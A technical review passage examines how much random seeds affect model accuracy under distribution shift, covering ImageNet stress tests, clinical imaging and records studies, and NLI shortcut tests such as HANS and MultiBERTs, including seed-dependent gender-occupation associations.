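Jordan names distribution shift as an exception to the finding that all runs are about equally good. He trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet 1,000 times and estimated the true standard deviation of the runs' accuracy on five test sets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs meant to be collected in the same way as the originals, so it should involve little shift. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

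| Test set | True standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The estimates exclude luck, so these networks do differ in how well they handle unfamiliar images. On sketches, the deviation is over seven times as large as on ordinary photographs. Jordan calculates that a batch of 50 runs would contain, on average, about one pair that differs by more than a point on sketches. Two runs picked at random would differ by only about 0.3 points, which most users would not notice in the average score.

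Jordan writes that the reason for the extra variance is unknown, but points to a possible explanation from a study of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If new inputs contain features that never appeared in training, the predictions depend on the starting weights, as in the two-weight model. Jordan's results fit this explanation, since sketches have many features that photographs lack, but they don't rule out other explanations.

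A run that scores well under one kind of shift has little advantage under others. Jordan compared the 1,000 runs' scores on every pair of test sets. The strongest relationship was between sketches and artistic renditions, two sets that both contain many sketch-like images. Scores on one accounted for 14% of the variance in scores on the other. For every other pair the share was below 1%, and for sketches and ObjectNet it was 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results show no sign of a generally robust run that a practitioner could identify with a single stress test.

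Much of the weakness of the link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images comes from the runs being nearly tied on ImageNet. Their observed ImageNet scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but their true accuracies had one of only 0.034, so chance accounted for over nine-tenths of the variance in the scores. Even if true ImageNet accuracy completely determined accuracy on sketches, the observed ImageNet score could explain only about 8% of the variance in sketch accuracy, and the observed link is weaker than that. The reason for the weak link makes no practical difference to someone choosing a run, who sees only the observed score.

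### Applying the noise test to the first experiment

The independent-errors formula also gives an upper limit on the spread that luck alone could produce in the ResNet-50 and BiT results, even without a record of which run missed which image. For a given average accuracy a, this limit is a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), the formula's value when every image is equally difficult.

Each ImageNet-C test has 50,000 images. For ResNet-50 on pixelated images, luck could produce a deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed deviation was 2.4 points, 13 times that maximum, so luck can't explain it. ResNet-50's deviations for low contrast and motion blur are also five or six times their maximums, and BiT's deviation for low contrast is more than eight times its maximum. The deviation for changed brightness is 0.3 points, only slightly above the maximum of 0.22.

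ObjectNet, however, has fewer than 20,000 images in classes that also occur in ImageNet, which puts the ceiling for ResNet-50 at a little over 0.3 points. The observed deviation of 0.2 is below that ceiling, so the accuracy figures alone can't show that these runs differ in quality on ObjectNet. Jordan's larger experiment suggests that ResNets do differ there by a small amount. The runs have almost the same overall accuracy on ObjectNet even though they disagree on half of its images.

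A team with its own runs can improve on the ceiling by recording every answer and applying the full formula. With few runs, the sample variance for each image is more accurate than raw frequencies, which understate the variance due to luck by a tenth when there are ten runs. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A standard deviation estimated from 50 runs is accurate to about 10%, which is more than enough for the pixelation result. Detecting a true variance that is only a twentieth of the total, as on CIFAR-10, would take thousands of runs.

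### Newer studies of seed spread

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. A network is certifiably robust at an input if a verification program can prove that no sufficiently small change to the input alters the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds. For comparison, the study cites an experiment by David Picard in which the accuracy of 50 ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%.

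The study also ran a version of Jordan's split test, correlating the seeds' scores on one test set with their scores on a second. The correlations were 96.3% for one dataset and 45.5% for another, compared with 3.1% in the accuracy result it cites from Jordan. The 96.3% figure is hard to explain by chance, though it comes from only ten seeds. Certified robustness also depends on what the verifier can prove, so two networks may differ less in actual robustness than in certified robustness.

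*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports even larger swings in accuracy, in small language-model-style networks trained on a synthetic classification task rather than photographs. The networks differed in starting point and data order. Neither factor affected in-distribution accuracy, but in the largest group of comparisons, changing one factor alone moved out-of-distribution accuracy by at least 10%, and the largest difference was over 90%. The swings may be so much larger than those on ImageNet because an artificial task can make two rules fit the training data equally well.

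*GRAIN* (2026) reports less dramatic results. It describes a shift between training and test data as known to amplify the variance between runs in computer vision. Its experiments create this shift by altering the training data, either making some classes rare or corrupting labels, while leaving the test images unchanged. When classes were rare, convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, lost accuracy but varied only modestly between runs compared with a vision transformer, a newer design.

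*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures how far an image must be altered to change a network's answer. With five seeds per training method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this distance varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. The researchers therefore considered one seed per model representative for their later CIFAR-10 experiments. That is reasonable for studying how the distance behaves over many images, but the variation between seeds may still be large enough to matter, and classifying digits is a much simpler task than classifying ImageNet images.

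### The choice of tests and the fixed pretrained model

The seed's effect on accuracy depends on the type of unfamiliar image, so no single figure describes it. Among the ResNets, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranges from about 0.2 points on ObjectNet to 2.4 on pixelated photographs. ImageNet-C alone has about fifteen kinds of image damage at five strengths, and even an average over all of them would depend on which kinds its designers chose.

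Accuracy also gives little information about which cue a run has learned. A ResNet-50 that does better on pixelated images than those trained with other seeds may rely more on overall shape, or its fine-detail features may happen to survive pixelation. These explanations predict different results on other images, so a contrastive test could distinguish them.

The BiT runs have a further limitation, because pretraining, the stage that takes the most compute, was done only once. All 30 runs share the features that the network learned from 300 million images, including any that depended on the pretraining seed. Their deviation of 0.8 points on pixelated images therefore measures only the effect of fine-tuning. Pretraining the network again with a new seed might shift all 30 results together, and more fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network would not reveal this.

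## Medical models tested on clinical shifts

Few people will give a classifier a heavily pixelated photograph, so a wide spread in accuracy on such images may matter little to users. Medical models face changes from ordinary practice, such as a new camera, a different stain for tissue samples or a different mix of patients. But medical labels take specialists' time, so some studies test on only a few hundred cases, and most compare only three to fifteen runs. Chance can therefore explain more of the spread than it could with 50 networks and 50,000 photographs.

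### Retinal photographs from a new camera

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes three medical experiments. The first tests a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Such a model is most useful where doctors are scarce, and it has to work with whatever camera the clinic owns. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. They tested the ten models on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

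The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen diseased eye than for a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test. However, only 287 images came from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test. They compared the standard deviations of the AUC on the two sets, allowing for the imprecision of each, and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.007. If the true deviations were equal, a difference at least this large would arise about seven times in a thousand.

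This is not conclusive, because the difference in test set size can by itself make the two deviations differ significantly. If errors on different images are independent, chance alone produces a deviation about 3.6 times as large on 287 images as on 3,712.

The calibration results are more persuasive. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the images to which it assigns a 30% risk show the disease. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar camera types, but markedly different ones on the new type. If a clinic referred every patient above a fixed risk, it could therefore refer too many patients using one model and too few using the other. This is only one of 45 possible pairs, though, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

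### Skin conditions across skin types

The second experiment used ten models that identify skin conditions, again fine-tuned from an ImageNet network with different starting weights. The researchers divided the test data by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I for the palest skin to type VI for the darkest. Accuracy varied more between models for some skin types than it did overall.

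Results vary more by chance in smaller groups, so D'Amour and colleagues ran a permutation test. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test cases, which turned each group into a random sample of the same size, and recalculated the variance between runs. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced at least as much variance as the real grouping.

| Skin type | Test cases | p-value |
|---|---|---|
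| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and the evidence for it is weak. Even if skin type made no difference, four independent tests would yield at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues expected to find nothing for type III, which dominates the data, or for type V, which has too few cases. Counting only the tests for types II and IV lowers the figure to 6%, but those two types had drawn attention because their accuracies varied most, so it is safer to count all four. The researchers call these results exploratory.

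On this test set, the accuracy gap between skin types is larger for some of the ten models than for others, so an auditor who tested a single run could still be misled. If the seed causes the difference, the auditor's verdict applies only to that run, and if the difference is due to chance, the verdict may be wrong even about that run.

### Kidney injury and the timing of blood tests

The third model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. Every six hours it estimates a patient's risk over the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The ensemble had 15 models, trained with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. Differences among the 15 models therefore reflect both the seed and the type of unit.

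Hospital records contain information about the hospital as well as the patient. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker used to diagnose kidney injury, in the morning as part of a broad panel of tests. When a patient needs closer monitoring, staff take extra samples at other hours, often with a smaller panel. The hour and the choice of panel can reveal that a doctor is already worried. A model that relies on these clues may fail in a hospital with different routines.

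The researchers made two edited versions of the test records. In the first, they shifted all the times in a patient's record by a fixed amount. In the second, they also removed the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. On the original records, all 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a 100-point measure of how well they find true cases without raising false alarms. On the edited records, the scores were lower and more widely spread, especially after both changes.

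To isolate the effect of the random seed, the researchers compared two models with the same type of recurrent unit. The edits changed both models' risk estimates substantially, but one model was far more sensitive than the other. The edits also pushed some estimates across the alarm threshold, mostly at different times or in different patients for the two models. Estimates near the threshold cross it easily, so the limited overlap is not surprising by itself. The difference in sensitivity is better evidence that the two models learned to rely on hospital routine to different degrees.

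Some of this reliance may be justified. Kidney function varies over the day, and the removed blood tests contain real information about the patient, so even a good model might change its estimates somewhat. The edits also only simulate a shift, and nobody has shown that a real change of hospital would make the two models differ as much. However, a model does not need to rely on the time of day, since a version trained without it performed equally well on ordinary records.

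### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

A pathology test involves a real change of hospital and shows a much larger effect. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. It does in half the patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

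The training data comes from three hospitals, the validation data from a fourth, and the final test data from a fifth, which the creators chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained a 121-layer network from scratch with ten seeds and tuned it in two ways. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Data used for tuning | Training hospitals | Fifth hospital |
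|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches from the training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Patches from the fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

With the first method, the ten models are almost equally accurate at the familiar hospitals, but their accuracies vary about 50 times as much at the new one. As with the genetic scores, performance on familiar data is little help in choosing among them.

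WILDS reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Leaving out two datasets, it reports an average deviation of 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution, and asks when underspecification is really a problem. But it compares models tuned by the second method. For Camelyon17, that method produces some models that do much worse at the familiar hospitals, so the ten are no longer equally accurate there. Camelyon17 is an outlier even within WILDS, and the other datasets support this scepticism better. When models that identify animals in automatic camera images were tuned on familiar cameras, their scores varied less across seeds at new cameras (0.6 points) than at familiar ones (2.0).

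Differences in staining, the dyeing of tissue to make cells visible, are one likely reason for the poor accuracy at the fifth hospital. Earlier work identified them as the main source of variation in this dataset. When the WILDS researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's slides into the training data, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the tissue itself is not too hard to classify. However, accuracy also varied more between seeds, with the deviation rising from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

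The 85,054 test patches also carry less information than their number suggests, because they come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide share its dye and tissue, so a model may get many of them wrong together. *Accuracy on the Line* tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by filling the data with altered copies of a few images. Shrinking the effective test set in this way increased the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy far more than shrinking the effective training set did. If all the patches were independent, luck could produce a deviation of at most 0.16 points at this accuracy. For luck alone to explain a deviation of 4.9 points, the patches could carry only as much information as about 94 independent ones, or roughly nine per slide. That is conceivable if patches from the same slide look much alike.

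*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a partial check that set aside 1% of the fifth hospital's patches. Models' accuracy on these patches had a 99.87% correlation with their accuracy on the hospital's test data, so models that do well on some of the patches also do well on the others. But all the patches come from the same ten slides, and testing whether a model works well for the whole hospital would require new slides.

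The researchers interpret the spread across seeds as severe underspecification. They also froze a trained network and retrained only its final classifier, with a method that produces a varied set of classifiers. At the two new hospitals, these classifiers differed from one another even more than fully retrained networks did, and their accuracy there was uncorrelated with their accuracy at the familiar hospitals.

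Part of the failure may nevertheless occur whatever the seed, because some cues that help at the training hospitals may reduce accuracy at the fifth. In similar experiments, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found classifiers that gained accuracy at the unseen hospital while losing it at the familiar ones. The WILDS results are consistent with this, since tuning on the fourth hospital raised average accuracy at the fifth by 4.5 points and lowered it at the training hospitals by 5.5.

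The large average loss appeared again in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), which reports a new run of the same type of network, selected on data from the training hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at the other. A single run can't show how much scores vary between seeds, but it does show how much they depend on which new hospital is tested.

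### Newer medical replications

The closest replication of the camera experiment also concerns diabetic retinopathy. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small network four times, each with a different random seed, on one collection of eye photographs and tested it on another. They scored its agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average score was 0.882 on the familiar collection, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on the unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

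The unfamiliar collection has 1,744 test images and the familiar one only 366, so chance alone should have made the unfamiliar scores vary less, yet they varied six times as much. Four runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation on the unfamiliar images could plausibly be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.2.

The seed also had a large effect on how many patients the model would have missed. Of the 457 unfamiliar images that called for referral to a specialist, the best run flagged 160 and the worst about 73. Even the best run missed about two-thirds of them, so choosing a better seed would not have made the model fit for use. Boumeshed and colleagues also found that skipping a contrast adjustment on the new images lowered one run's agreement score by 0.129, more than twice the deviation across seeds.

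*Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours on scans from an African dataset. Changing only the random seed of one system's detector made as much difference as switching systems for the tumour core, but far less for the whole tumour.

Some chest X-ray models vary little between runs. *GLINT* (2026) reports three runs of a model that links X-rays with text, tested without further training on each task. The standard deviation of its AUC was below 0.01 on several datasets but reached 0.03 on other tasks. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), the spread depended on the pretrained network. Across three fine-tuning seeds, two networks had deviations of at most 0.001, while a third had one of 0.014. With only three runs per model, either study could easily have missed an occasional bad run.

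### Disagreement without a clinical shift

Like the CIFAR-10 networks, equally accurate medical models can disagree about individual cases even on familiar data. For the main experiment in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks, 50 for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The researchers could statistically distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best network in their group. Yet at least one network in a group disagreed with the rest on many test images, from 1.2% in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

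An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so two networks picked at random disagree less often than the 50% figure suggests. In one ultrasound group, accuracies differed by as much as 16 points, and a larger test set might have shown that this was a real difference in quality.

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks and sending the cases they disagree on to a doctor. This would catch many predictions that depend on the seed, but not the images that all 50 networks misclassified in the same way, and a change of hospital may well produce more of those.

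*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* gives a formula for how much seed variation blurs a comparison between two tumour-outlining models, A and B. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores is

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here n is the number of test cases, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of each model's score from case to case, r is the correlation between the two models' scores, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. More test cases shrink only the first term. If both seed deviations are one percentage point, SE never falls below 1.4 points, so a difference smaller than about 2.3 points cannot be confirmed at the usual 5% level, however many test cases there are. The formula applies to claims that one method is better than another. A hospital comparing two finished models can ignore the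 seed terms, because it will use those exact models.

The one-point figure may be too high. It comes from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, where chance in the selection of cases adds to the apparent effect of the random seed. The paper acknowledges that its simulations may exaggerate the problem for larger test sets.

### Testing a model before local use

The safest course is for a hospital to test the exact model it will use on its own patients, and to test again after any retraining. Given the deviation found for Camelyon17, two runs of the same pipeline would typically differ by 5.5 points at the fifth hospital. A good local result for last year's model therefore would not guarantee one for this year's, even if the supplier had changed only the random seed.

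Such a test can be small and still catch a serious failure. With 300 independent cases and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so the hospital would easily notice a fall from 98%. But it could not reliably tell which of two runs was better if their accuracies differed by only a few points.

It is not known how often clinical shifts produce a spread as wide as Camelyon17's. Its ten runs show that the spread is large, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of about 3.4 to 8.9 points. But all ten were tested on one hospital, chosen for its unusual appearance, and WILDS leaves out datasets on which accuracy did not fall much. A better estimate would require repeating the runs at many hospitals not chosen for being difficult, rather than adding more runs at this one.

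## Natural-language inference models that score alike and generalize differently

Tests of language models can avoid two weaknesses of the medical studies, because researchers can generate a thousand sentence pairs that test the same point of grammar and can fine-tune a small language model a hundred times. Sampling error then explains very little of the difference between runs.

Natural-language inference is the task of judging how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The model answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". Living in Carrollton neither implies nor rules out having a house there, so that pair is neutral. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a standard source of training data, with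 392,702 crowdsourced training pairs from several genres.

### A shortcut that rarely fails on MNLI

If every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually "entailment". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. A model that always follows the rule is therefore right on 89% of these pairs, and its mistakes lower its accuracy on the whole training set by less than 0.07 percentage points.

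Even these 261 pairs provide little training signal against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by treating a dropped negation as a contradiction, and still rely on word overlap everywhere else. The ordinary test is also a poor way to detect reliance on the rule. If its 9,815 pairs have the same mix as the training data, only six or seven break the rule.

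McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen therefore built a stress test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made up of words from the premise.
- Subsequence: accept any unbroken string of words from the premise. This wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise. This wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

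For each shortcut, HANS has five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 sentence pairs, for 30,000 in all. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one answer, "non-entailment", so guessing gives 50%. Three linguists who did not know the test averaged 97% on a sample of it. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the shortcuts were right or wrong, so they probably weren't using the shortcuts.

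### One hundred fine-tunings of one network

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI from the same pretrained copy, changing only the random seed. These included the two models that differed so widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Each run made three passes over the data and adjusted all the weights, not just the final classifier's.

Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% across 100 runs, a gap of 1.2 points. By the independent-errors formula, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.37 points, which would make the expected gap between the best and worst runs nearly two points. The range of scores is therefore not evidence that some runs were better than others.

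The runs also mostly agreed on individual pairs: on average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of them. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, about a third of the mistakes a typical run makes. A few of those 526 pairs are arguably mislabeled. One is labeled "entailment" although its hypothesis attributes a statistic to a report that the premise never mentions.

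The results on HANS were very different. The table shows percent accuracy on seven of the fifteen constructions where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. The correct answer in these cases is to reject the inference.

| Inference to reject | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
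| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
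| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Chance can't explain the spread in accuracy on pairs with exchanged subjects and objects (top row). With 1,000 pairs and an average accuracy of 19%, chance could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 14 times as large, so chance accounts for no more than about 0.5% of the variance.

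The 1,000 pairs all come from one template, however, and differ only in their nouns and verbs. They reliably show how a run handles that sentence pattern, but they are weaker evidence about how it would handle the same exchange in a longer or less tidy sentence.

Even the best run accepted about a third of the false inferences made by swapping subject and object. The seed determined how often a run followed the shortcut, but none of the 100 seeds produced a model that had clearly learned to distinguish subject from object for this task.

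The spread also means that an earlier reported score may not be typical of BERT. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reported 0% accuracy for BERT on exchanged subjects and objects, but the 100 later runs, which started from the same kind of pretrained network, averaged 19%. For conjunctions, the earlier paper's figure of 39% was much closer to the later average of 45%.

### Constructions on which every run behaved alike

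The variation is concentrated in the part of HANS where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Averaged over the five constructions in each group, accuracy there has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, compared with 2 points where the subsequence shortcut gives the wrong answer and 4 where the constituent shortcut does. Where the shortcuts give the right answer, the standard deviation is at most 1 point in all three groups.

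On at least five of the fifteen constructions where the shortcuts fail, no run scored above 5%. With passive sentences, for example, no run's answers reflected who did what to whom. Every run accepted at least 99% of the valid inferences, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", but also at least 96% of the invalid ones, in which the subject of the passive sentence is also the subject of the active one.

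The runs averaged at least 96% accuracy on all but one of the fifteen constructions where the shortcuts work. The exception was valid inferences from a premise containing a conjunction, where they averaged 83%. They rejected 17% of these valid inferences, compared with 45% of the invalid conjunction inferences in the table. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but part of their success on the invalid ones may come from a general tendency to reject inferences from conjunctions.

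BERT can avoid the shortcuts behind these uniform failures without losing accuracy on MNLI. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* also reports that BERT did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus sentence pairs like those in HANS, and that its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, against 84.1% without the added pairs. Changing the seed could not reveal this, because all 100 runs shared a pretrained network, an architecture and a training set with very few counterexamples to the shortcuts.

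### Artificial tasks with no counterexamples

Earlier experiments used artificial training data with no counterexamples. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. The networks were trained to replace each input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's own set. The 100,000 training inputs were 5 to 10 symbols long, and none contained the same symbol twice. A network that had learned only the replacement rule would have no trouble with repeated symbols or other lengths.

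They trained 50 networks that differed only in seed and tested each on 2,000 inputs of each kind. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the seeds, then the average for all 50 with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test inputs | Seed 5740 | Seed 10000 | Seed 30468 | All 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.86 | 99.86 | 99.87 | 99.85 (0.03) |
| Repeated symbols | 45.70 | 98.55 | 86.35 | 86.67 (13.39) |
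| 1–4 symbols | 56.55 | 32.80 | 96.35 | 64.36 (18.61) |
| 11–15 symbols | 97.60 | 0.15 | 12.90 | 32.09 (20.63) |

The networks trained with seeds 5740 and 10000 have the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, but one handles almost every long input and the other almost none. The one that does worse on long inputs does better on repeated symbols. Across all 50 networks, accuracy on long inputs and accuracy on repeated symbols had a correlation of −0.71, so choosing the best network on one test would tend to give a poor one on the other. The differences between seeds remained even though Weber and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and other settings using inputs with repeated symbols and unusual lengths.

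Another artificial task tests whether a network has learned a rule of grammar or a rule about word position. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, because they are the same word. The two rules differ on "The dog that can swim will bark". The first gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?", and the second gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" If the training data contain only questions on which the rules agree, either rule fits the data.

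In 2018, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 networks of each of six types on ambiguous data of this kind. According to the summary by McCoy and colleagues, some types learned the same rule in every run, while for others the rule depended on the seed. In a follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), networks of a single type produced the correct first word for anywhere from 17% to 90% of unfamiliar questions. The data were equally ambiguous for all six types, so the consistency of some types suggests that an architecture's inductive bias can be enough to determine which rule a network learns.

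But a strong bias does not guarantee the right choice. McCoy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply several lookup tables in succession. Most failed on new combinations of the tables, and so few generalized well that a sample of ten runs might easily have included none of them.

Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 pairs are counterexamples, so it comes close to the artificial datasets in how rare they are, even though people wrote its sentences naturally and nobody removed counterexamples on purpose. There is less reason to expect the same spread between models on constructions for which MNLI has thousands of informative examples.

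### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 BERT runs started from one pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that new pretraining runs would make the results even more variable. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a larger version of BERT, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each network on MNLI 20 times.

Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about a point, from 83.4% to 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS varied widely, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.07. The researchers also used older stress tests that, for example, misspell words or append the phrase "and true is true" to a sentence. Accuracy on most of these also varied by much more than a point. A run's rank on HANS barely predicted its rank on any of the other tests, with correlations between about −0.1 and 0.2. This resembles the results for image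 classifiers under different kinds of shift.

To see how much the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour and colleagues calculated an F statistic for each test. It compares the variation between groups of runs that share a pretrained network with the variation inside those groups, and is about 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. With 20 runs in each group, one can convert F into the approximate share of the variance due to the pretraining seed:

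share = (F − 1)/(F + 19).

For HANS, F was 4.95, which puts the share of variation due to pretraining at about 16%. For misspelled sentences from familiar genres, F was 25.1 and the share was about 55%. These estimates are rough because they come from only five pretrained networks, but they suggest that fine-tuning caused most of the variation on HANS and less than half on some other tests.

The pretraining seed can also affect accuracy on more ordinary data. It accounted for about half the variance in accuracy on MNLI pairs from genres that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. The effect was tiny, however, because the accuracies of all 100 runs lay within one percentage point of each other.

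In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times with the smaller, standard version of BERT. They fine-tuned each network five times and measured the percentage of cases in which two runs gave the same answer.

| Test pairs | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, pairs on which the shortcuts fail | 88.3 | 81.9 |

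Using a new pretraining seed increased disagreement between runs by about 55% on both test sets, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the hard HANS pairs. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that agreement fell by more percentage points on the hard HANS pairs (6.4, against 3.5 on MNLI), but the similar proportional increases in disagreement give no sign that the seed's effect was specific to unfamiliar sentences.

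Accuracy on the hard HANS pairs could vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. On MNLI, the additional mistakes mostly cancel out in the accuracy score, as they did for the CIFAR-10 networks.

The 25 networks can also be compared with the public copy of BERT that many experiments share. The public copy scored higher than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and lower than all of them at answering questions about a text. Differences in the training set-up may explain some of this. Still, as with the BiT runs, fine-tuning one copy many times can't show how another pretrained network would have done on HANS.

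### Associations between gender and occupation

Some shortcuts matter because they reproduce social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues used their five pretrained networks to study a task in which a model rates how similar two sentences are. They compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for many other occupations. They then calculated the correlation between the difference in ratings and the percentage of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. The correlation would be about zero for a model that did not associate gender with occupation.

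Across 100 runs, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the runs performed about equally well on the task. In a second task, the model had to identify the person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found values from 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed made nearly as much difference as changing the type of model.

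The more accurate runs did not reliably have stronger associations. The rank correlation between accuracy and association was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A company that measured the association could choose a run where it was weaker and lose little or no accuracy. By the conversion used for HANS, the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in the sentence-similarity task and 26% in the pronoun task.

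Sellam and colleagues found a larger role for pretraining in a similar pronoun test. Their correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy stayed at 62.6% ± 1.2 points. They averaged five runs for each pretrained network, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Shuffling the runs between networks reduced it to 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining. Pretraining had a larger role partly because they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, which left the later training much less to change.

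Training 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained networks confirmed the difference. The classifiers trained on one network averaged 0.37, and those trained on another averaged 0.57 (p = 0.009).

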